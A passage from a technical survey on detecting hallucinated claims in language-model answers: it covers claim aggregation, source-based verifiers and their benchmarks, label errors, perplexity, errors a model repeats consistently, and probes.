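A tester with access to hidden states can avoid the extra calls. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes them. On Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long answers. Training the probe required thousands of labelled entities, and the automatic labels matched a person's in only 42 of 50 cases.

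### From claim scores to a verdict on the answer

Some systems need one decision about the whole answer, such as whether to show it. The strictest rule rejects an answer if any claim is flagged. Milder rules average the claim scores or, most simply, reject the answer when the share of flagged claims reaches a limit.

Suppose a test flags 60% of wrong claims and 10% of right ones, and that its errors are independent. For answers with 25 claims, the chances of rejection are:

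| Rule | No wrong claims | One wrong claim | Ten wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any claim flagged | 93% | 97% | almost 100% |
| At least a fifth of claims flagged | 10% | 16% | 94% |

The strict rule rejects nearly every answer, including most that contain no errors. To reject only 5% of fully correct answers, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% per claim. The milder rule separates good answers from very bad ones but usually accepts an answer with one error, even if that error is a dangerous drug dose. Errors within an answer are probably correlated, which would make the strict rule's false-alarm rate somewhat lower.

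Bouchard and colleagues found the same trade-off. Averaging the claim scores gave the best overall match with the share of correct claims. Using only the least trusted claim lowered the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. They still suggest this stricter rule for high-risk uses, where missing one false claim matters more than misjudging an answer's general quality.

It is often better to act on the claims themselves. Bouchard and colleagues removed low-confidence claims and had a model rewrite the answer from the rest, which takes one more model call. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, removing the lower-confidence half of the claims raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. Out of every 100 claims, this removes about 23 of the 28 wrong ones, but also about 27 of the 72 right ones. The shorter text may also seem more certain than it should, because readers can't see what was removed. Marking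 the doubtful claims in the original answer instead lets readers see them and decide which ones to check.

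## Checking an answer against a source text

Checking an answer against a source text can expose an error that the model makes every time, which comparing its answers with one another can't do. Many systems already have a source text because they search a collection of documents and have the model answer from what they find, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Even with the right document, a model can make things up. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 ranking by the company Vectara, which measures how often models add unsupported statements when they summarise a text. For the latest models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google, the rate was between 6.5% and 19.2%.

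### The procedure

1. Split the answer into claims that a reader can understand on their own, as in the previous section.
2. Select the passages most relevant to each claim. A search program can rank them by shared words, by the similarity of their embeddings, or by both.
3. Pair each passage with the claim and have a verifier score how well the passage supports it.
4. Keep the highest score. If it reaches the threshold, the claim counts as supported.

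The last step counts a claim as supported if at least one document supports it. This definition comes from *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a widely used family of small verifiers. The verifier needs only two labels, because contradiction and neutral both count as unsupported. A true claim is therefore unsupported if the document never mentions it. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) says that a system meant to keep answers within their sources needs this convention.

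Keeping only the strongest evidence makes sense because most passages have nothing to do with a given claim. But a claim then passes if one passage supports it, even when another contradicts it, so a tester whose documents may disagree should also record the strongest contradiction. The rule also misses support that is split between two passages, for instance when one names a chemist's university and another names the city the university is in. Joining the passages into one text before scoring solves this.

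Every extra passage also gives the verifier another chance to make an error. If it wrongly finds support in 2% of irrelevant passages, and its errors are independent, an unsupported claim will pass about 10% of the time with five passages and 33% with twenty.

The number of checks grows with both the number of claims and the number of source documents. In an example from *MiniCheck*, biographies of 110 to 150 words contain 26 to 41 claims each, so checking every claim against five documents takes 130 to 205 runs of the verifier per biography.

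### Why sentence-pair models failed on whole documents

Entailment models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences. When researchers first gave them a whole article and its summary, the models did barely better than guessing, with 52% accuracy in a test cited in *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021). In that paper's own pilot experiments, such models failed on documents of 50 sentences or more.

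Even a short document can cause trouble. In one of their examples, a document has four sentences and its summary has three, the last of which is unsupported. Given both texts whole, an entailment model put the probability of entailment at 0.91. Laban and colleagues then split both texts into sentences and scored every pair:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
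| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Strongest support | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The same model now shows that nothing supports the third sentence. The simplest version of SummaC scores the whole summary by averaging the bottom row, which gives 0.67, compared with 0.985 without the third sentence. A tester looking for errors should keep the individual scores, because an average hides a single bad sentence in a long text. For example, nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04 average 0.89.

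A single mistakenly high score can also set the maximum, so a second version of SummaC uses all the scores for a summary sentence. It counts how many scores fall into each of 50 equal bands and learns from examples how much weight to give each band. On six sets of labelled summaries, it reached a balanced accuracy (explained below) of 74.4%, about 5 points above earlier methods.

### Verifiers built for the job

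Comparing sentence pairs fails when no single source sentence contains all the evidence. *MiniCheck* gives an example from a broadcast interview about flight delays. The host says that airlines blame weather and labour problems, which they call beyond their control. The guest replies that weather is understandable but that the airlines should sort out their labour problems. A summary then states that experts disagree with the airlines about both. This is wrong about weather, which the guest accepts as a reason, but a verifier has to read the two speakers together to see the error.

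AlignScore, a verifier from 2023, splits the document into longer passages of a few hundred tokens, compares each sentence of the answer with every passage, and keeps the highest score for each sentence. Its developers trained it on entailment and several related tasks.

*MiniCheck* creates training examples that require combining sentences. GPT-3.5 splits a claim into facts, and GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that support it only when taken together. GPT-4 then writes a document that contains all these sentences and therefore supports the claim. Leaving out one sentence of a pair gives a nearly identical document that doesn't support the claim. A second method removes one sentence at a time from real documents to find which claims lose their support.

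The researchers trained small models on 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 ordinary entailment pairs. The best model, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy at about a 400th of the cost and beat earlier specialised verifiers by 4 to 10 points. It did this without splitting sentences into smaller claims. But the synthetic documents averaged fewer than 200 words, much shorter than a typical news article or report.

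A general language model can read all the passages and the claim in one prompt, which is flexible but expensive. According to *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, checking every example in the LLM-AggreFact benchmark could cost $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model run on one's own hardware.

The extra cost is most worthwhile for claims that take several steps to check. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 language models with a later version of MiniCheck that has 7 billion parameters. It used macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results. On ordinary claims, OpenAI's o1 scored 85.4 and MiniCheck 82.0. On CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other complex formats, the scores were 75.1 and 59.3. Putting nine worked examples in the prompt helped nearly every language model, so a tester who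 gives only an instruction will probably underrate them. Training on synthetic multi-step examples also helped a small verifier with 8 billion parameters, raising its CoverBench score from 58.5 to 66.0.

In 2026, several companies released a third kind of verifier, called a decision model. It takes a question with a fixed set of possible answers and returns one of them with a probability, without writing any text. One of these, TypeSafe's Jev, costs far less than a frontier language model for the same check.

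Some errors are harder for models to recognise than others. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) planted known errors in accurate summaries and asked models to name the type. GPT-4o correctly named 76% of entity errors, such as swapped names, but only 3% of reversed links, where a summary turns a cause into an effect or changes the order of two events. These figures understate detection, because a model may notice an error but misname its type. They still suggest that any test of a verifier should include some reversed causes and event orders.

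### Error rates in late 2026

The standard benchmark is LLM-AggreFact, which *MiniCheck* introduced. It now combines 11 datasets in which people judged whether a document supports a claim. The claims come from summaries, search-engine answers, Wikipedia and other sources.

Its leaderboard ranks verifiers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims a verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Plain accuracy would be misleading because the datasets have such uneven proportions of supported and unsupported claims. In RAGTruth, the largest, 92% of the test claims are supported, so a verifier that accepts everything would have an accuracy of 92% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. The leaderboard averages each verifier's balanced accuracy across the 11 datasets.

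Decision models had the five highest published averages on 15 November 2026. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells GauntletScore, report a slightly higher average for their own system.

| Verifier | Average of 11 datasets | AggreFact-CNN | ExpertQA | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 87.8 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 90.5 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 67.3 | 59.0 | 87.3 |
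| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 65.5 | 60.6 | 89.0 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 67.2 | 59.9 | 87.0 |
| d1-ultra | 78.5 | 63.9 | 60.2 | 89.2 |

GauntletScore breaks each claim into parts and has models from different companies, which Hobbs and Hinson call readers, check them. Two inexpensive decision models check every claim. A general frontier model is added unless both confidently find support, and it was needed for about four claims in five. Evidence against a claim counts only if two readers agree. The 95% interval for GauntletScore's average runs from 78.5 to 80.5, so the order of these six systems means little. Scores depend far more on the dataset. All six systems score around 60 on ExpertQA, which contains experts' questions, and 87 or more on RAGTruth.

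Two verifiers with nearly the same balanced accuracy can make quite different errors. The next table counts unsupported claims as wrong answers, supported claims as right answers, and rejections as flags. The first four rows average the rates over the 11 datasets. The last two pool all 495 claims in Do Rosario and Atef's study, so the two groups of rows are not directly comparable.

| Verifier | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
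|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 77% | 18% |
| Its reader A, a decision model | 67% | 11% |
| Its reader B, a decision model | 66% | 12% |
| Its reader C, a general model (sample of 2,992 claims) | 80% | 20% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 77% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86% | 27% |

Do Rosario and Atef tested Jev and GPT-6 Astra on the same 495 claims. Jev's balanced accuracy was 73.3 and Astra's was 73.8, a difference well within chance, but Jev approved 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14.1%. Astra also rejected more of the supported claims. A tester who looked only at balanced accuracy would miss these differences. Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims and Jev about 5 cents, but Astra may well be worth the money if an approved false claim could hurt someone.

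Filtering Jev's verdicts by their probabilities can also reduce wrong approvals. Do Rosario and Atef kept only the most confident 35% of verdicts, and among these Jev approved 2.1% of the unsupported claims. The other 65% then need a different check. Sending the less confident cases to Astra cut the cost to $2.92 per thousand claims at about the same balanced accuracy, but sending the same number of randomly chosen cases worked equally well.

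### Why scores fall on full-length news articles

AggreFact-CNN pairs full-length news articles with summaries of several sentences. GauntletScore has the best result so far at 76.45, ahead of 70.1 for the next system. The verifiers accept nearly all the good summaries but miss many of the bad ones. GauntletScore accepted 95% of the supported summaries but caught only 33 of the 57 unsupported ones, while Reader A alone caught 21.

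Length is part of the reason. Across all the datasets, reader A's balanced accuracy was 80.2 on documents under 200 words and 74.7 on those of 800 words or more. Another part is that a typical bad summary is mostly right, with one wrong time or quantity or two people swapped, and a verifier that judges the whole summary at once tends to pass it. *SummaC* described this failure five years earlier. GauntletScore correctly judged 15 summaries that reader A got wrong, and eight of those gains came from reading the summary one sentence at a time. Splitting a long answer into claims therefore still seems worthwhile, even though *MiniCheck* found no need to split single sentences.

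The 95% interval for GauntletScore's result is wide, from 69.8 to 83.0, because only 57 summaries were labeled unsupported. Some of those labels are probably wrong.

### Errors in the answer key

Seo and colleagues checked the human labels in 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact. Four language models judged every example. Two people then examined the 344 examples where at least one model disagreed with the human label and its reasoning passed an automatic review. They found 117 mislabelled examples (6.7% of the 1,749) and 159 ambiguous ones (9.1%).

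Some cases were ambiguous, such as when a document had 1000.3 where the claim had 1000, or when it left out a person's full name. In one news example, a reader had to know that the "Red Devils" are the football club Manchester United.

These errors limit how accurately any score can measure a verifier's performance. A perfect verifier would score about 89 out of 100 on a set like this, losing 6.7 points to wrong labels and another 4.5 to ambiguous cases if those went either way at random. The leaders on LLM-AggreFact are one point apart, which is less than either loss.

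The corrections also change the rankings. MiniCheck's macro F1 rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but o1's rose from 72.7 to 85.4, and MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among the nine models compared. This comparison may favour large language models, because language models selected the labels that people re-examined. The ranking excludes the four models used for this selection, but other models may have similar biases. Label errors that all four missed are still in the data.

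AggreFact-CNN's labels changed more than most. The sample had 47 supported and 47 unsupported summaries before the corrections, and 62 supported, 21 unsupported and 11 ambiguous ones after. If a similar share of the leaderboard's 57 unsupported labels are doubtful, a verifier that accepts some of those summaries may be more accurate than its score indicates.

*Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) found errors in the other direction. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but people who give a single label to a whole summary seem to pass it if most of it is right. Five language models judged each sentence separately in four benchmarks. Human labels generally matched the average of the sentence verdicts better than they matched the worst verdict. The difference was clear in two benchmarks and weak in the other two, including AggreFact-CNN.

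The manual review is more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models rejected at least one sentence. These made up 2% of the summaries labelled faithful in AggreFact-CNN and 40% in the multi-sentence examples from the rest of LLM-AggreFact. An annotator reread some of the rejected sentences and found that 10 of 13 and 22 of 28, respectively, were unsupported. The samples are small, but they suggest that some apparent false alarms on this benchmark are errors that the human labellers missed.

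When the human labels are wrong, a strict verifier loses points for catching errors the labellers missed, and a lenient one loses points for accepting claims they wrongly rejected. The mix of these labelling mistakes varies by dataset, so no single correction will fix the published scores. A tester choosing between two verifiers whose scores differ by a few points would learn more by running both on a few hundred carefully labelled claims of their own.

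### An entailment model against language models

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, November 2026) compared a standard entailment model with general language models. The researchers collected 2,035 scientific and clinical claims, each with one source document. A search program chose the five most relevant sentences for each claim. A DeBERTa entailment model scored the sentences one by one, while three small language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B) each read all five together. The possible verdicts were "support", "contradict" and "not enough evidence".

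The language models were right on 77% to 81% of the claims. The entailment model was right on 37%, which is below the 50% it would have scored by always answering "not enough evidence". When the two kinds of model disagreed, the language model was right in 76% to 78% of cases, the entailment model was right in 12% to 14%, and both were wrong in the rest.

Much of this gap comes from how the study combined the entailment model's scores. It added up the entailment and contradiction probabilities over the five sentences and compared the two totals, ignoring "neutral" to keep four irrelevant sentences from outweighing one relevant one. But when all five are irrelevant, the verdict depends on tiny entailment and contradiction probabilities. For one claim, 97% of the probability was neutral. Entailment had 55% of the remaining 3%, just over the 52% threshold, so the verdict was "support".

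In this way, the entailment model gave a definite verdict on 978 of the 1,025 claims that lacked evidence. The researchers had tuned the rule on 166 claims, none of which lacked evidence, so the tuning could not reveal the problem. On the test claims that had evidence for or against them, the entailment model was right 74% of the time and the language models 70% to 78%. The study gives good reason never to discard the neutral label, but it is weaker evidence that entailment models are poor verifiers.

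Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues also tried accepting "support" or "contradict" only when both models agreed, and answering "not enough evidence" otherwise. Giving a weak second verifier a veto in this way mostly produces more false alarms. With Qwen3, the rule corrected 11 wrong verdicts and overturned 133 right ones. With Llama, the precision of "support" verdicts rose from 87% to 91%, but the share of supported claims that the system recognised fell from 74% to 58%.

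### When the source is wrong or the passage is missing

Even a perfect verifier would give some misleading verdicts. Suppose the tester checks two claims from the biography of Karin Ahlmark, the invented chemist from the previous section, against a long directory of scientists. The search program keeps three passages per claim, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Claim | Strongest score among the three passages | Verdict | In fact |
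|---|---|---|---|
| Ahlmark was born in 1911 | 0.98 | supported | false |
| Ahlmark won a state prize | 0.05 | unsupported | true |

The directory entry reads "Karin Ahlmark, b. Uppsala 1911", but the year is a misprint for 1913. The verifier correctly reported that the directory supports the claim, so a better verifier wouldn't catch the error, but a second source might if it doesn't copy the first. In the earlier example, a consistency test flagged this claim because four of five new samples gave a different year. If the model had learned the misprint from its training data, the samples would probably have agreed with the directory.

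The prize is in the directory too. One passage says that the government gave Ahlmark its research medal in 1952, and the verifier would have scored it 0.93. But the passage contains neither "state" nor "prize", so the search program ranked it sixth, too low to reach the verifier, and the check gave the same result as it would for an invented prize.

Searches for evidence often miss the relevant passage, even in short documents. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues tested this on scientific abstracts. For 56% of claims, the top-ranked sentence was one that people had marked as evidence. At least one such sentence was among the top three for 84% of claims and among the top five for 94%. For the other 6%, a verifier that reads only the top five sentences would have to reject the claim or approve it for the wrong reason.

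Large collections are much harder to search. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested complete fact-checking systems on four datasets. Replacing the retrieved evidence with passages selected by people raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. For social-media claims about climate, the systems had to search some 394,000 scientific abstracts, and the best method's first 20 results included only 26% of the relevant ones. On these claims, language models were less accurate when given keyword search results than when given the claim alone. Poor evidence can therefore be worse than none, although the labels in this dataset also seem to be partly guessable from the wording of the claims.

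If the source fits into the verifier's input, the tester can skip the search and avoid this kind of error, but the verifier then has to process a longer text. If it doesn't fit, rerunning rejected claims with more passages will recover some of the true ones, but it will also let through a few more unsupported claims, for the reason given earlier. Saving the passages with each verdict lets a reviewer see whether the verifier was wrong about the evidence or never received it.

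### Whether uncertainty scores help once there is a source

A model given the right passage should assign lower probability to statements the passage doesn't support, so its uncertainty might reveal them without a verifier. Ansari and Agrahari tested this in October 2026 in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, using four models and two question sets. Their main score was perplexity, which rises as the model assigns lower probabilities to the words of an answer.

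They first made small unsupported changes to answers, such as a different name or date, and matched the altered and faithful answers for length. Perplexity separated the two with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91 across the eight combinations of model and question set. Semantic entropy did worse than perplexity in six of the eight, and the best of three other checks, one of them an entailment model, did worse in all eight. But this test suits perplexity, because the model is likely to give an inserted detail a low probability.

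The models' own errors were harder to detect. When each model received only one retrieved passage, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.29 in one combination and 0.20 in another. An AUROC below 0.5 means that unsupported answers tended to look safer than supported ones. In some cases, the passage lacked the decisive fact and the model filled it in from memory with high confidence. Each of these two values is based on 100 answers, and only seven answers were supported in the second combination, so the exact values are uncertain. With two passages, the AUROC was about 0.75 in both combinations.

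On 875 human-labelled answers from RAGTruth, perplexity averaged only 0.58. Combining it with other token probabilities and the distance between the answer's and the source's embeddings raised this to 0.64. The leading verifiers have a balanced accuracy of 87% to 91% on RAGTruth as a whole. The measures and the selection of answers differ, but the gap is large enough to make a verifier the better choice whenever there is a source to check against.

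Perplexity may still be useful as a first check in systems that expose token probabilities, since it takes little compute. In the test with altered answers, every combination had a perplexity threshold at which at least 95% of flagged answers were unsupported, and flagging at that threshold typically caught about 37% of the unsupported answers. The verifier is still needed when perplexity is low, because a model that ignores an incomplete passage and answers from memory can be just as confident as one that has read the right passage.

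## Wrong answers that the model repeats every time

A model that answers confidently from memory often gives the same answer in every sample. If that answer is wrong, a consistency test will usually pass it.

### Why agreement cannot reveal them

Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia in all ten samples, and also gives the same wrong year for a treaty in all ten. Semantic entropy and the majority share depend only on the sizes of the meaning clusters, so both questions get an entropy of zero and a majority share of 100%. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this limit when they presented semantic entropy as a test only for confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily between samples. The test also can't detect a lie that the model repeats in every sample.

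Drawing more samples helps only up to a point. A hypothetical model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. For 560 of the right answers, all samples agree, however many the tester draws, and for the other 140, at least one sample always differs. Of the 300 wrong answers, 60 appear in every sample, so drawing more doesn't expose them. Each of the other 240 has an 80% chance of appearing in any one sample.

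| Samples per question | Varying errors that agree by chance | Repeated errors | Share of unanimous answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79 | 60 | 20% |
| 10 | 26 | 60 | 13% |
| 30 | 0 | 60 | 10% |

Extra samples remove the varying errors from the unanimous group but leave all 60 repeated ones.

The model is also unlikely to produce the right answer by chance. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, examined wrong answers that two models had given with high confidence. On average, the first token of the right answer had a log-probability about 10 lower than the first token the model chose. This made it roughly 18,000 times less likely for Mistral-7B and 34,000 times less likely for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

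### How common they are

Tan and colleagues counted repeated errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and school science questions. Larger models gave far fewer wrong answers that changed when the question was repeated, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of larger models' errors.

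The number of wrong answers that a model repeats every time depends on the sampling temperature, which was 0.5 in this study. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.9 at temperature 1 and has only one other possible answer. The chance that 15 samples all repeat the error is 21% at temperature 1 and 83% at 0.5. A tester who sampled the same models at temperature 1 would probably find fewer of these errors.

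The next table gives several detectors' AUROCs for separating each kind of error from right answers, averaged over four models and the two question sets. The probes use the answering model's hidden states to predict whether its answer is wrong.

| Detector | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
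| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.81 | 0.91 |

For semantic entropy, the individual AUROCs ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 on repeated errors and from 0.82 to 0.92 on varying ones. The low scores follow almost directly from how the study defined a repeated error. If every wrong answer in a test set scores zero, none can score above a right answer, and only ties add to the AUROC, each counting as half. When 80% of the right answers also score zero, for example, the AUROC is 0.40. The more informative results are that repeated errors persist in large models and that detectors that don't rely on agreement also do worse on these errors.

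In a pilot test on SQuAD, *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* found that about 12% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers were identical in all ten runs. Counting wrong answers that were merely reworded between runs would raise that share. *HACK* drew six answers per question from three models and found a mix of right and wrong answers on only 3% to 5% of questions. On the rest, the models were right every time or wrong every time, though the wrong answers may have differed from one another.

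Faulty grading can inflate all these counts. A right answer that the grader marks wrong is usually one the model repeats, so it looks exactly like a repeated error. Tan and colleagues checked 300 of their automatic grades by hand and disagreed with one.

### How post-training makes errors more confident

Tan and colleagues suggest that repeated errors may come from misconceptions in the training data or from biases in post-training, the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Huang and colleagues provide evidence for the second cause. They compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. They counted a model's temperature-zero answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

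| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Share of confident answers that are wrong, base | Share of confident answers that are wrong, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. The share of confident answers that are wrong, shown in the last two columns and calculated from the paper's counts, matters more to a tester. It grew less, by a factor of about three to ten, because post-trained models also give many more right answers with high confidence. Even so, confident answers went from nearly always right to wrong up to a quarter of the time.

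Two annotators reviewed 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were wrong. But the paper's tables give different counts of confident errors for Qwen3-8B, 1,768 in one and 924 in another, so the multipliers are only approximate.

Some of the increase comes from the chat format. Without that format, the post-trained models still made confident errors 4 to 14 times as often as the base models. In a family of models based on Llama 3.1 8B, confident errors rose at every training stage, from 63 in the base model to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after preference training, and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

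The preference stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Its loss for one pair is

−ln σ(βΔ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), Δ is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one, and β is a constant. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so training always favours a wider gap, even when the model has no knowledge that would tell the two answers apart. But the pressure fades quickly. It is proportional to σ(−βΔ), which is 0.5 when βΔ = 0 and only 0.02 when βΔ = 4.

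Huang and colleagues limited how far the gap could grow. After one pass through the training data, this cut Mistral-7B's confident errors by 2%, from 1,630 to 1,591. After eight passes, it cut them by 35%, but mainly because standard DPO had made the problem much worse by then.

The paper also reports that, at temperature 0.7, 68.4% of Mistral-7B's confident errors and 72.3% of Qwen3-8B's persisted across ten samples. The main text presents the Mistral figure as a share of errors, but an appendix describes similar figures as shares of the generated answers. If the appendix is right, 68.4% is an upper limit on the share of Mistral's errors that recurred in all ten samples.

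The same paper reports that semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on post-trained ones, but it doesn't specify the questions behind these figures. An appendix reports values similar to the 0.51 for agreement among ten samples, 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen, on 500 right and 500 wrong answers that were all confident. The 0.51 probably comes from a similar selection, in which case it isn't evidence that semantic entropy fails on post-trained models in general. Farquhar and colleagues also tested post-trained models, on questions they had not selected for confidence, and reported an AUROC of 0.79.

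Prompting the same model to reconsider removed few of its confident errors. In a test on Llama 3 8B, an instruction to express uncertainty removed 5.6% of these errors but kept only 65% of the right answers. Voting over ten samples removed 6.8% of the errors and kept 97% of the right answers.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

Models make some confident errors on questions they can answer correctly. *HACK* counts a question as known if the model answers it correctly in all six attempts. The researchers then changed the surrounding prompt, for instance by adding an ordinary instruction to be accurate, and the models got 4% to 14% of the known questions wrong. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful and "meticulously accurate" responses.

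Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the question set and the measure of certainty. Semantic entropy was one of the three measures, so a threshold on it would have accepted some of these errors. The researchers set each threshold where it best separated right from wrong answers, so a badly chosen threshold is unlikely to explain the result.

The model answers each of these questions correctly under at least one prompt, so varying the prompt can expose an error that resampling cannot. It may not, however, because the confident errors recurred under different prompts more often than other errors did.

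### False claims that follow from earlier ones

In a long answer, one false claim can make later ones look certain. Suppose a model wrongly writes that Karin Ahlmark, a hypothetical chemist, was born in 1911, and then that she entered university at 18, in 1929. If a tester keeps that text in the prompt and repeatedly asks when she entered university, the model may answer 1929 every time because it calculates the date from the false birth year.

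In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured semantic entropy on false claims in long answers by four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The study separated the first claim in each run of consecutive false claims from the rest.

| Model | Semantic entropy, first false claim | Semantic entropy, false claims that follow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | −28% |
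| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | −31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | −34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | −34% |

Follow-on claims also outnumbered first claims by nearly four to one (10,900 to 2,858), so a threshold that catches most first errors could still miss much of the false text.

The comparison includes only false claims. If true claims late in an answer also have lower entropy, the test may separate true claims from false ones about as well there as it does earlier. The labels came from a Claude model with web search, and nobody checked them by hand.

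Chakrabarti also found that false claims cluster. In answers by the 8-billion-parameter model that mixed true and false claims, the next claim was false 50% of the time after a false claim and 29% of the time after a true one. This may be partly because neighbouring claims concern the same obscure detail. A tester who checks claims by asking new questions could leave out the earlier text so that the model can't build on its previous error, provided each question makes sense alone.

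### Agents that fail the same way each time

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, looked for repeated failures in agents, models that take a series of actions before answering. Each of four models attempted 200 HotpotQA questions ten times. The available actions were searching a small set of documents, opening one, and giving a final answer. A model counted as consistent on a question if its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions.

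Overall, the models were right on 82% to 87% of the questions they handled consistently, compared with 41% to 65% of those where they took four or more different paths. On the hardest questions, however, the automatic grader marked 52 of the 61 consistent results wrong.

About 30% of those 52 were grading mistakes, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul". That leaves about 36 real errors, or 60% of the consistent results. One person made these judgements. The study defined hard questions as those where under 40% of runs were correct across all four models, so a high error rate is partly a result of how the questions were selected.

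The figures for all 200 questions are not affected by that selection. Each model gave consistent but wrong results on between 5.5% and 10% of the questions. These results accounted for 61% of the errors by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate of the four, and 25% of those by Llama 3.1 70B. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that repeated errors remain as models improve. The repeated errors also explain why taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points.

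Two runs can take the same actions and still draw different conclusions from the documents.

### Comparing the answer with a second model's

Checking the answer against a suitable source text is the most direct way to catch a repeated error. Where no such text exists, a tester can ask another model the same question. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made repeated errors. For most of the others, the second model should give a different answer in at least some samples.

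Even so, models' errors are not independent. *HACK* took questions that both models in a pair could answer and compared which ones each got wrong under a changed prompt. Both models were wrong on 9% to 16% of the questions that at least one got wrong. If their errors were independent, this overlap would be about 3% if each model had an error rate of 5%, and about 8% if each had an error rate of 14%, the highest in the study.

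Models of similar size also lack much of the same knowledge. The overlap reported in *HACK* implies that when one model can't reliably answer a trivia question, a second can't either about four times in five. The second model often exposes an error by giving a different wrong answer, so a disagreement doesn't show which model is right, if either is.

In the earlier example, the model gave the same answer in all 30 samples for 620 questions, and 60 of those answers were wrong. If a second model repeats 10% of those errors and gives different answers to the rest, it exposes 54 of them. If it also disagrees with 15% of the 560 right answers, it raises 84 false alarms, so only 39% of the 138 flagged answers are wrong. The flags are still useful if a person or a search can settle the disagreements.

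The 9.6% comes from one pair of models that differ in developer and size. Models trained on the same web pages, or on each other's output, may share more misconceptions. A tester can measure the overlap by collecting a few hundred answers that the first model repeats and that have been graded wrong, then counting how many of them the second model also gives.

### Reading the model's internal states

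In the comparison by Tan and colleagues, probes detected repeated errors better than any other method, though they were less accurate when trained on questions from the other set. *HACK* also found that uncertainty-based methods missed a much larger share of confident errors than of errors in general, while probes detected both about equally well. Training a probe on extra examples of confident errors improved it slightly.

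Huang and colleagues trained simpler probes on 2,000 right and 2,000 wrong answers, all of them confident. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across three versions of Mistral-7B, depending on the version and the layer probed. The models' internal states therefore contain some information about correctness that agreement between samples does not reveal.

Tan and colleagues then added a second model, which processes the question and the first model's answer without generating its own. Another probe scores the answer from the second model's hidden states, and the final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores. On repeated errors, this raised the average AUROC from 0.75 to 0.83 when the training questions came from the other set, and from 0.81 to 0.86 when they came from the same set. The addition requires only one extra run of the second model.

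In a separate test with Qwen2.5-7B as the answering model, the choice of second model affected the gain:

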